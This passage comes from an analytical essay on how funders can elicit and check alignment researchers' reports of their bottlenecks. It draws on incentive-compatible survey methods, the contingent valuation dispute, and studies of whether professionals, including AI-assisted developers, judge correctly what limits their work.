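A fixed total also doesn't show how much a group needs overall. In India, Hussam and colleagues asked owners to rank their neighbours against one another and to place each one within the wider community. The forced ranking was somewhat less informative than the community placement about who would gain from a grant, perhaps because neighbours resembled one another. Nothing was at stake in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether ranking discouraged lies. A funder could ask groups how to split a grant, but it needs other evidence to decide how large the grant should be.

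### Other reasons to shade an answer

The head of an organisation usually answers surveys on its behalf. She may know that her team lacks a good research plan, but her staff could lose their jobs if she said so. It is much safer to say that the team lacks money or can't find enough senior people. Surveys by funders may therefore understate shortages of ideas more than shortages of anything a grant can buy. Money is a particularly safe answer, which may be partly why CSET's respondents asked for grants most often.

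Loyalty to a research agenda can have a similar effect. A researcher who thinks experiments on large models are the field's best hope may report a shortage of compute to help that work, even if her own group has enough. She may consider this public-spirited, but the funder would still mistake her answer for a fact about her group.

Other respondents repeat what they know the field believes. After the organisers of the 2026 summit announced that talent was the binding constraint, "talent" became an easy answer for anyone who hadn't thought about the question. Applicants can also learn what a particular funder believes. Coefficient Giving publicly encourages grantees to budget more for compute and salaries, so an applicant who wants to agree with it can name those as bottlenecks.

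None of the surveys of AI and alignment researchers described earlier tested directly for strategic answering. Their organisers did not report telling a random half of respondents that money depended on their answers, as Hussam and colleagues did. The surveys therefore do not show how often, if ever, alignment researchers answer strategically.

### Anonymity, real choices and auctions

If a survey is anonymous, the funder can't reward individual respondents for their answers, and respondents can more easily admit to a shortage of ideas. But groups that use a lot of compute would all benefit from a larger compute programme, so they still have a reason to exaggerate their need for it. The field is also small enough that a respondent's topic, team size and city may identify her, and anonymity won't reassure her if she suspects this. If her identity does stay hidden, the funder can't compare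 her answer with what her group later buys.

Publicity may not discourage lies when people have something to gain. Hussam and colleagues told a random half of their groups that neighbours would see one another's rankings. This made reports about other people more accurate when nothing was at stake, but not when lottery tickets were at stake. The estimates were imprecise, so publicity could still have had some effect.

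Another remedy, modeled on the die in Quebec, is to offer several real choices and carry out one at random. A funder could ask a group to choose between $100,000 for salaries and 10,000 GPU-hours, then between $100,000 for salaries and 20,000 GPU-hours, and so on up to 50,000. The group should answer each question as if it were the only one, because any of the choices could be the one carried out. If the group prefers the salaries to 20,000 GPU-hours but prefers 30,000 GPU-hours to the salaries, it values a GPU-hour at between $3.33 and $5 of salary money.

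This fails if the group can move money around. A group that already rents GPUs could take the free compute, cancel its cloud contract and spend the savings on salaries. It would choose compute whenever the hours would cost more than $100,000 to rent, so its choice would depend on the market price of compute rather than on its bottleneck.

Repeated dealings with funders can also distort answers. Vossler and colleagues show that a procedure that otherwise gives participants a reason to answer honestly can stop doing so if they think their choices will also shape a broader policy. Alignment groups often return to the same few funders, so they may choose compute now in the hope of a larger compute programme next year.

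Auctions make groups give something up. A funder could auction a block of 10,000 GPU-hours, with groups bidding money from their unrestricted grants and the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. A group that values the block at $40,000 should bid exactly that. If it bid $30,000, it might lose to a rival who bid $35,000, when a $40,000 bid would have won the block for $35,000. If it bid $50,000, it might have to pay $45,000 for something it values at $40,000.

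However, the highest bidder may just have the most money. If there are only three or four serious bidders and they know one another, they could also easily agree to keep bids low. No group should bid more than a cloud provider charges for the same service, so auctions are most informative about resources that groups can't easily rent elsewhere.

### Scoring answers against other people's answers

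None of these remedies helps much with a question such as "What limits your research?", because the funder can't check the answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward truthful answers to questions of this kind. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

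score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions. Suppose everyone predicts that 25% of respondents will answer "compute" and 75% will answer "staff". If 40% answer "compute", each of them scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. The 60% who answer "staff" each score log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22.

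The scoring rewards honest answers because people learn about others from their own situation. A researcher who is short of compute has some evidence that others are too, so she should expect the shortage to be more common than her colleagues predict. Answering "compute" therefore gives her the best expected score, even if she thinks she is in the minority, and she has no incentive to repeat the consensus.

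Prelec's method needs many respondents, but a later version for two-option questions works with as few as three. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) tested this version in the field and found evidence that respondents maximised their expected reward by answering truthfully.

In India, Hussam and colleagues tested a formula for paying business owners to report truthfully. They promised half of their groups that people who said what they truly believed would earn about 100 rupees extra on average, or two-thirds of a day's wage, but did not explain the formula. Payments made people less likely to favour relatives and close friends. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, payments more than doubled the accuracy of reports when lottery tickets were at stake. But that improvement was in owners' reports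 about others. Payments did little to improve their reports about themselves, which are what a bottleneck survey collects.

A funder could instead pay researchers to report on what limits other groups. In a small field, though, they would often be reporting on friends, rivals or possible employers. A bonus of a few hundred dollars also won't deter a researcher from slanting her answer if she thinks that doing so could bring her group another $2 million.

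Collusion is also easy when there are few respondents. Suppose six of 20 researchers are short of compute, and everyone predicts that 30% will say so. If five others secretly agree to answer "compute" as well, its share rises to 55% and all 11 score about 0.61, so the five improve their scores by lying. Alignment researchers, many of whom have mathematical training, could work this out if the funder published the formula, and might not trust the scheme if it didn't.

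Choice-matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, is easier to explain. It adds a second question that asks the respondent to make a choice with real money at stake. Sometimes she gets the result of her own choice, and sometimes she gets the result of the average choice among people who gave the same answer as she did to the first question. If people with similar needs make similar choices, it is in her interest to answer the first question truthfully so that the organisers group her with people like herself.

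Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, tried this with 195 residents of Warsaw. They asked residents how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public places, and how they would split 1,000 złoty between themselves and a charity that plants forests. People stated significantly higher values for the solar panels under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. Nobody knows the true values, so the result can't show which method was more accurate. Under choice-matching, only 58% said they definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% in the ordinary survey.

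Zawojska and Krawczyk report that Myers and colleagues used this method in 2020 to ask scientists how the pandemic had disrupted their research. A funder could pair "What limits your work?" with a real choice between compute and staff time. But with 30 respondents and five possible answers, only two or three people would choose some of the answers, and they might guess who else had chosen the same one. Choice-matching and Prelec's scoring also reward sincerity rather than accuracy, so a researcher who is wrong about what limits her work still does best by reporting what she believes.

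## The dispute over contingent valuation and what it implies for these surveys

Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for something that has no market, such as a clean coastline. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether courts and governments should act on the answers. In the process they developed two checks, the scope test and the adding-up test, that a funder could build into a bottleneck survey.

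### The Exxon Valdez and the NOAA panel

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled at least 11 million gallons of oil. Few people used the area for recreation, and one estimate put the direct loss from cancelled trips at only $4 million. But many Americans who would never go there still cared about the place. Economists call the value these people place on it existence value or passive use value. Later in 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that claims for damage to natural resources should include this value.

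People's purchases and travel don't reveal existence value, so the state of Alaska paid for a survey. Richard Carson and five colleagues used it to estimate that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012) recounts in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* that Exxon saw the results and then settled for roughly the same sum. About $2 billion of the settlement was Exxon's own spending on response and restoration, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

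Exxon also paid economists to study whether contingent valuation had flaws so basic that nobody could use it to prove existence value in court. A company in this position would normally have offered its own, lower estimate of the damage instead (Banzhaf 2016, *Constructing markets*).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for future spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the research on contingent valuation. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys were "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". For lawsuits it recommended in-person interviews and a scope test, which checks that stated value rises with the amount of the good on offer. The panel would call a survey unreliable if its answers responded inadequately to scope. Two decades later, Chapman, Bishop and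 colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, and their opponents were still arguing over that phrase.

### The critics' argument

Diamond and Hausman (1994) made the case against the method in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* Hausman (2012) restated it more strongly in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*. Their argument has four premises:

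1. No market price exists to check the answers against, so the answers can be credible only if they are consistent with one another.
2. Consistent answers would rise with the amount of the good, but real answers barely do.
3. The values people give for the parts of something should add up to the value they give for the whole, but they don't.
4. The best explanation is that respondents have no settled preference to report. They express an attitude, such as approval of wildlife, and attach a sum of money to it.

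Diamond and Hausman concluded that the method was unsuitable for assessing damages or for weighing the costs and benefits of public projects.

The best-known evidence for the second premise is an Exxon-funded experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues in 1993. They asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Some read that 2,000 birds would die, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The amounts offered by the three groups did not differ significantly.

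Diamond and colleagues tested the third premise with a survey about wilderness areas in Montana. Suppose developers threaten areas A and B. If saving A is worth $30 to someone, and saving B is worth another $25 to her once A is safe, then saving both should be worth about $55. (The sum is approximate because paying for A leaves her with slightly less money.) The answers about Montana did not add up this way. In 2012 Hausman predicted the same failure for Prince William Sound and an invented "Prince Andrew Sound." He expected people to offer about as much for either one as for both.

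The psychologists Schkade and Payne found evidence for the fourth premise when they asked people to think aloud while answering the bird survey. Many were confused and looked for outside cues to settle on a figure. Hausman believes respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly".

Researchers disagree about what people express when they do this. One theory is that they enjoy the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation* (Nunes and Schokkaert, 2001) measured such motives and found that they helped explain the answers in a survey that had failed a scope test. But the results of 11 experiments by Baron and Greene (1996) generally did not fit this theory, and suggest that people respond more to how prominent a type of good is than to its quantity.

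### The defenders' replies

Carson points out that the shoppers also read that "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population would die. Someone who mainly cares whether the population survives could reasonably treat all three as small losses. This doesn't explain the answers of anyone who cares about each bird. But when Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

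By 1997 Carson had found 30 experiments in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and gave significantly different answers. Two were large in-person surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia. In both, people valued the larger programme almost twice as much as the smaller one. These results disprove the claim that every survey of this type must fail, but they don't show how often surveys pass, because Carson counted only successes.

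He also doubts that adding-up is a fair test, because respondents who value area B have to imagine that they have already received and paid for area A, which is difficult. In an experiment with real goods, students' valuations of coffee and pizza also failed to add up. This suggests that inconsistent valuations of wilderness reflect how people value things in general rather than a defect specific to surveys. Even if the method is no more inconsistent than people's valuations of ordinary goods, a court that needs an accurate figure may not be reassured.

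Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, conceded part of the fourth premise. He accepted that people may construct their preferences as they answer, but thought that what matters is whether the result is stable. People also construct preferences in shops, and he quoted Solow's remark that the think-aloud transcripts "sound a lot like Bob Solow in the grocery store".

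For some goods, economists can compare survey answers with behaviour. If people drive three hours to fish in a lake, the cost of the trip indicates what fishing there is worth to them. Carson and colleagues collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies. Survey values averaged 89% of the values inferred from behaviour, and the two had a correlation of 0.78. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers goods that people use, not the existence values that started the dispute. Carson also noticed that published ratios cluster either near one or at very high values, which suggests that economists tend to publish the results they expect.

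Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, reviewed the research between the two spills and separated several standards that the debate had often mixed up, including whether answers match what people do when payment is real, whether they agree with estimates from other methods, and whether they vary as economic theory predicts. A survey can meet one standard and fail another. Scope and adding-up tests check whether answers vary as theory predicts, so passing them doesn't establish that people would pay the amounts they state.

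### The dispute since Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused an even larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A team working for NOAA surveyed the public for the damage assessment. According to World Oil's *BP Gulf oil spill damage valued at $17.2 billion in new study*, households would pay an average of $153 in extra tax to prevent a similar spill. Multiplied by about 112 million households, this gives the $17.2 billion that the team published in *Science* in 2017, two years after BP settled.

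BP responded much as Exxon had. Whitehead (2024) reports in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that BP funded a new round of research critical of these surveys, including *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015). In that study, one group valued a whole clean-up programme and other groups valued its four parts. The study concluded that the values of the parts did not sum to the value of the whole.

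Whitehead reanalysed their data. He estimated that the four parts were worth $1,114 in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole programme ran from $234 to $2,062. Since $1,114 falls inside that interval, he concluded that the data were too imprecise to show a failure. He is right, but the data are also too imprecise to show a pass, because even if the $1,114 were exact, the parts could be worth anywhere from about half as much as the whole to nearly five times as much.

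The two sides also count scope tests differently. Desvousges and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2012 and found that only just over a third of studies clearly passed. They classed a study as "mixed" if some of its results were statistically significant and others were not. Whitehead objects that this penalises economists who report extra checks. One of his own papers counted as a pass only because a journal had made him remove the analyses in which the effect disappeared.

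He prefers to ask whether the size of the effect is plausible. He measures it with a *scope elasticity*, the percentage change in stated value divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. If people would pay $50 for a programme and $60 for one twice as large, the elasticity is 20% ÷ 100%, or 0.2. With thousands of respondents, an elasticity of 0.02 could be statistically significant and still be far too small to be plausible.

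Oil companies or governments have paid many of the people on each side. Carson led the economic work on the government's Exxon Valdez claim, and Whitehead consulted for Florida after the BP spill. The experiments still count as evidence, but neither side's summary of the literature is neutral.

### Is some number better than no number?

Carson argues that governments which refuse to use surveys to value nature leave it out of the calculation, which amounts to valuing it at zero. Zero is almost certainly wrong, so an imperfect estimate should be an improvement.

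Hausman still prefers "no number" to a contingent valuation estimate. He argues that a court can ask experts what it would cost to restore the habitat, and Congress can decide without a survey. Carson replies that restoration costs have no direct connection to what the public loses. Taken to an extreme, the approach would let a company destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and restore some prairie in Nebraska instead.

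Carson's argument is weaker for research funders. A foundation that ignores surveys doesn't have to value compute at zero, because it can still read applications, talk to grantees and look at what they buy. A survey is useful only if it improves on the decision the foundation would make anyway. Suppose its staff pick the better purchase in 70% of cases using their own judgement, but would pick it in only 60% by following a survey. Replacing their judgement with the survey would make the foundation's grants worse, but the survey would help in cases where the staff could otherwise only guess.

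A rough estimate can be enough to choose between options that differ greatly. At a 1984 conference on the method, Arrow regarded errors of 50% in either direction as tolerable, since scientists' estimates of pollution damage were no more accurate. If a survey showed that compute would buy four times as many experiments per dollar as staff time, compute would be the better purchase even with errors of that size. But errors that large would make the survey useless for choosing between two nearly equal inputs.

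### What carries over to research bottlenecks

Diamond and Hausman blamed poor answers partly on respondents' lack of experience. Most people have never bought protection for seabirds or seen what it achieved. This objection applies less to a group leader who rents GPUs every month, but it applies fully to a theorist who has never used a cluster.

The first premise of their argument is also weaker here. Nobody can observe how much a distant coastline matters to someone who never visits it, but a funder can give a group compute and see what the group does with it, so the funder doesn't have to judge survey answers by their consistency alone.

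In other ways, bottleneck surveys are worse than the contingent valuation surveys economists fought over. Households in the Deepwater Horizon survey considered paying more tax themselves, whereas a researcher who asks for compute would be spending someone else's money. Carson defends only carefully built surveys, which describe a specific plan and convince people that they would have to pay. His team's Exxon Valdez questionnaire was 39 pages long, with 14 more pages of maps and photographs, while CSET's median respondent finished in eight minutes. So the evidence that good contingent valuation surveys pass scope tests doesn't show that a tick-box question about bottlenecks would pass them.

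Most of these surveys also never vary the amount on offer. CSET asked everyone about the same change, a doubled budget. Myers and Tham came closer by randomising the size of an imaginary grant, though they didn't vary the amount of a particular input such as compute. A scope test can't be applied to "Is compute your main bottleneck?" because the question contains no amount. If Baron and Greene are right that people respond to the prominence of a category, researchers may answer "compute" because it is widely discussed in AI, and would give the same answer whether the offer was 100 GPU-hours or a million.

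Answers could also depend on whether a survey asks about gaining something or losing it. Hausman's other long-standing complaint is that people demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Early surveys found that the first amount was four to 16 times the second. Carson replies that economic theory allows for large gaps and that they also occur in markets. A foundation that plans to move money from salaries to compute should therefore ask its grantees what they would lose as well as what they would gain. If it asks only about the gain, it may approve a change that they would regret.

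### A scope test for a bottleneck survey

A funder could divide groups at random into two halves and ask both the same question, with a different percentage in each half:

> Suppose that over the next year your group received extra compute equal to [10% / 50%] of what it used last year. You could not sell it or use it to replace compute you already pay for, and your staff and other funding would stay the same. How many more experiments of your usual size would you finish?

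Showing each percentage to a separate half of the respondents is important because someone who sees both will probably make her second answer larger just to look consistent. Percentages also suit groups of different sizes better than a fixed number of GPU-hours.

The groups in the worked example show what sensible answers would look like. Each has ten researcher-months, and the first two used 6,000 GPU-hours last year.

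| Respondents | Extra experiments with 10% more compute | Extra experiments with 50% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, short of compute | 0.6 | 3 |
| Adjustable recipe | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Fixed recipe, with 12,000 GPU-hours | 0 | 0 |
| Answers that fail the test | 2 | 2.2 |

The offer in the second half is five times as large, so the average answer should be roughly four or five times as large if most groups resemble the first two. Groups with plenty of compute answer zero in both halves, which lowers both averages proportionally and doesn't change the ratio. In the last row the average rises by only 10%, a scope elasticity of about 0.03. Respondents who answer like this are probably expressing a general view that compute would help. The funder should decide what ratio would count as failure before it sees the answers, or it will be tempted to accept any ratio.

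Flat answers can occasionally be correct. A group with a fixed recipe and 9,500 GPU-hours needs only 500 more to keep all its researchers busy, so it would gain half an experiment from either offer. The follow-up question "How much extra compute could you use before something else held you back?" would identify such groups. Groups may also doubt that a funder would deliver the larger amount, much as Carson thinks people doubt that governments can carry out very large projects.

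To make groups consider the cost, the funder could ask them to choose between the extra compute and $5,000 for salaries. The share choosing compute should be clearly higher in the half offered more of it. If 40% choose compute in both halves, the funder has learned that 40% of groups like the idea of compute, but not how much they want.

### An adding-up test for a bottleneck survey

If a funder asks what more compute, more staff, and both together would be worth, the first two answers need not sum to the third, even if all three are truthful. For example, an extra researcher may add nothing until the compute arrives.

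Diamond's version avoids this by asking about the second part as if the first were already in place. The funder assigns groups at random to one of three questions, each ending "How many more experiments would you finish this year?" The last column of the table gives the answers for the fixed-recipe group with 6,000 GPU-hours.

| Version | Situation in the question | Truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
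| A | You receive 5,000 extra GPU-hours. | 4 |
| B | You already have the 5,000 extra GPU-hours. You now also receive one more researcher-month. | 1 |
| C | You receive 5,000 extra GPU-hours and one more researcher-month together. | 5 |

The averages should satisfy A + B = C. If they were four, four and five, A and B would add up to eight, but C would be only five. The critics found this pattern with wilderness areas, and here it would suggest that researchers give a similar answer to any offer of help. The test would also fail if A + B were well below C, which could mean that researchers asked about one input forget how much it would help with the other.

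This test is stricter for research than for wilderness. People who pay for area A have less money left for area B, so their values need not add up exactly. Forecasts of finished experiments should add up exactly, because the order in which the survey introduces the inputs can't change the total count. The coffee and pizza examples therefore don't excuse a failure here. If the answers don't add up, at least some of the forecasts are wrong.

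Carson's practical objection still applies, since respondents to version B may forget to assume they already have the compute. The funder could ask them how they would use it before introducing the researcher.

Precision is a bigger problem, as it was for the river and lake survey. If answers have a standard deviation of three experiments and 40 groups answer each version (120 in total), the margin of error on A + B − C is about 1.6 experiments. That would be enough to detect a gap of three experiments but not a gap of one. A funder with fewer grantees could ask each group all three questions several weeks apart, though some might remember their earlier answers.

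A respondent who doubles every forecast, whether by mistake or in the hope of a larger grant, passes both tests, because the doubled forecasts still add up (8 + 2 = 10, just as 4 + 1 = 5). Failing either test is a good reason to disregard the size of researchers' answers, but passing both doesn't show that the compute would produce the experiments they predict.

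## Whether researchers know what limits them

A researcher can answer a survey honestly and still be wrong about what limits her work. When she says her group is short of compute, she is partly reporting things she has seen, such as a cancelled experiment or a long queue for GPUs. But she is also predicting that more compute would produce more research, and she hasn't seen what her group would have produced with more compute.

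Few studies have asked professionals for a prediction of this kind and then measured whether they were right, but one study of AI coding tools did.

### A trial that compared belief with measurement

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the AI tools available between February and June 2025 made expert programmers faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the study with 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

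The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
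| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but it had made the tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers recorded their own working times, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise. Each completed only about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the tasks varied in difficulty. The study's estimate is imprecise even with all 246 tasks, so no developer could have reliably worked out the effect from their own experience. An alignment researcher usually has even less evidence, because she doesn't get extra compute for a randomly chosen half of her projects.

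Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They could not completely rule out that the experiment's design affected the result. The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well, and isn't an estimate for today's much more capable tools. The important result for funders is the gap of 39 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured.

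### What METR found next

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helped, because the developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some people declined to take part for the same reason, and others were probably put off because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour.

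Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts three of them from 20 hours each to two, and makes no difference to the other seven, which take two hours each. AI would reduce her total from 74 hours to 20, a saving of 73%. If she submits only the seven short tasks, the trial would show no saving.

Developers also found it harder to record their time, because they often worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates. The developers' enthusiasm may therefore have been closer to the truth by then than in early 2025, but the second trial can't show how close.

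METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the *value* of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. For the same reason, a funder who asks how many more experiments a group would run with extra compute could overestimate how much the compute would help, if the group had sensibly decided to skip those experiments.

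METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate, but they could also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work from other respondents. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

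About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. It is good evidence that experienced professionals can get even the direction of an effect wrong, but it covered 16 developers using one kind of tool, so it can't show how often alignment researchers misjudge their bottlenecks, or by how much.

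### Why people rarely report a shortage of ideas

A shortage of compute is easy to notice because jobs wait in a queue or the cloud bill exceeds the budget. A group that lacks good ideas may not notice, because it can list the experiments it cancelled but not the better ones it never thought of. CSET's question about dropped projects therefore could not reveal a shortage of ideas.

People may also lack the skill to notice the problem. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning compared students' scores on tests of logic, grammar and humour with their own guesses. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but guessed they were at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to do well and to recognise when they have done badly. Critics attribute part of the gap to statistics, since someone with a very low score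 has little room to guess too low. If Kruger and Dunning's explanation is even partly right, it would apply to research ideas, because a researcher uses much the same judgement to think of a project as to decide whether it is any good.

When a project fails, people tend to blame something other than themselves. Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled 266 studies in 2004 and found that people were more likely to attribute good outcomes than bad ones to their own lasting qualities. The average difference was almost one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. A researcher with this habit would attribute a successful paper to her insight and a failed one to having too few GPUs.

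A researcher who blames a failure on a broken cluster may well be right. Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that such explanations can come from ordinary reasoning rather than vanity. Someone who usually succeeds has good reason to look for an unusual cause when she fails.

Poor judgement can also look like a shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. Each participant got a research problem and up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU. Participants described their experiments and the same AI coding agent ran them all, so programming skill made little difference. The study then compared how much GPU time participants needed to reach the same score. A participant who needed half as much time as another had twice the "experimental taste".

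By this measure, better judgement has the same effect as more compute. At the end of its 40 hours, OpenAI's o1, an older model, had results that the best human experts would have reached in an estimated 7% of that time, or less than three hours. A researcher who chose experiments as badly as o1 would also run out of GPU time, and could truthfully report that more would help. But a colleague's advice on which experiments to skip might help more and cost less.

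Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts could measure their progress with a score. Alignment researchers often have to rely on their colleagues' opinions, which vary. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they had discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% for the preferences they felt strongly confident about.

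The same model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good. Agreement was higher when the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Still, a researcher with mediocre ideas could easily find a colleague who likes them, and so never learn that her ideas are what limits her research.

Researchers who lack good ideas are even less likely to report it when a survey doesn't list it as an answer. Adding the option would help only those who already suspect the problem. A funder could instead ask each group to describe the next three experiments it would run if compute were free, and have several outside researchers discuss and score them. If a group says it lacks compute but can't name an experiment that any of these reviewers would want to see, compute is probably not its main problem.

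### What researchers know that outsiders don't

Researchers have information that a funder can't easily get. A group leader knows which projects she dropped, which candidate turned down a job and how long her team waited for GPUs. A grant officer sees only a short application and may have little idea what the group would do with another engineer.

METR's 2025 trial supports this argument in one respect. Outside economists and machine-learning experts received detailed information about the study, but their forecasts were further from the result than the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues also used the developers' forecasts for each task to adjust for its difficulty. The developers could know a great deal about their tasks and still misjudge AI's effect.

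Psychologists have similarly found that people can be unaware of why they made a choice. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When an interviewer suggested that position had affected them, almost all denied it. The effect became clear only when the researchers compared many shoppers, so someone watching a single shopper would have missed it too.

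Research groups are probably better informed than the shoppers, because they spend months on a project and discuss why it is going badly. But a leader who remembers dropping a project when the cloud bill arrived doesn't know whether it would have worked, and may not know whether a cheaper version would have answered the same question. Funders should therefore trust her account of events more than her explanation of them. They could ask, "Which projects did you drop last year, and what happened just before you dropped each one?" If ten groups describe similar events, a funder can see a pattern that no single group could.

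METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or people who study productivity about the gains from AI, since they see more than one person's work. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from a panel of 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers had kept their gains from AI, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. So a programmer who uses AI might report that everything is going well while the person who checks her code falls behind. In an alignment group, the research lead might be the first to notice that experiments now finish faster than anyone can interpret them.

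### How quickly a correct answer expires

Even a group that knows what limits it today may need something else in six months, because AI agents are taking over parts of research. The group in the earlier example has 10 researcher-months and 12,000 GPU-hours, and each experiment needs one researcher-month and 1,000 GPU-hours. Suppose it also has 15 experiments worth running. AI agents then halve the staff time per experiment, and later a funder doubles the group's compute.

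| Situation | Experiments the staff could run | Experiments the compute could support | Experiments worth running | What limits the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 12 | 15 | Researchers |
| Agents halve the staff time | 20 | 12 | 15 | Compute |
| The funder also doubles compute | 20 | 24 | 15 | Ideas |

The group's staff stays the same throughout, and each of its three answers is correct at the time. But a funder who used the answer from the first situation to pay for more researchers in the second would add nothing to the group's progress.

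The agents also need compute. If they use another 200 GPU-hours per experiment from the group's own supply, 12,000 GPU-hours are again enough for only ten experiments. The group then finishes no more experiments than it did at the start, but compute has replaced half of the labour, which frees five researcher-months for other work.

This kind of change is happening quickly at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on these figures, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on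 more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models rated how automated each one was. Their ratings may be too high, and a share of tasks isn't the same as a share of research results. But the rise is so large that Anthropic's answer to "Do you need more engineers?" could easily have changed between February and August.

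Skill at choosing experiments may not stay scarce for long either. In TasteVal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt on each task with 2.3 times the efficiency, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

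The tasks were easier to assess than much of alignment research. They ran on one GPU and gave participants a clear score, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a wholly new component, and neither did any of the human submissions, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive.

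TasteVal didn't test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In Baig and colleagues' test of AI safety proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents matched human researchers on broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. But it scored proposals by their similarity to work that people later published, so an excellent idea that nobody had pursued would have scored badly.

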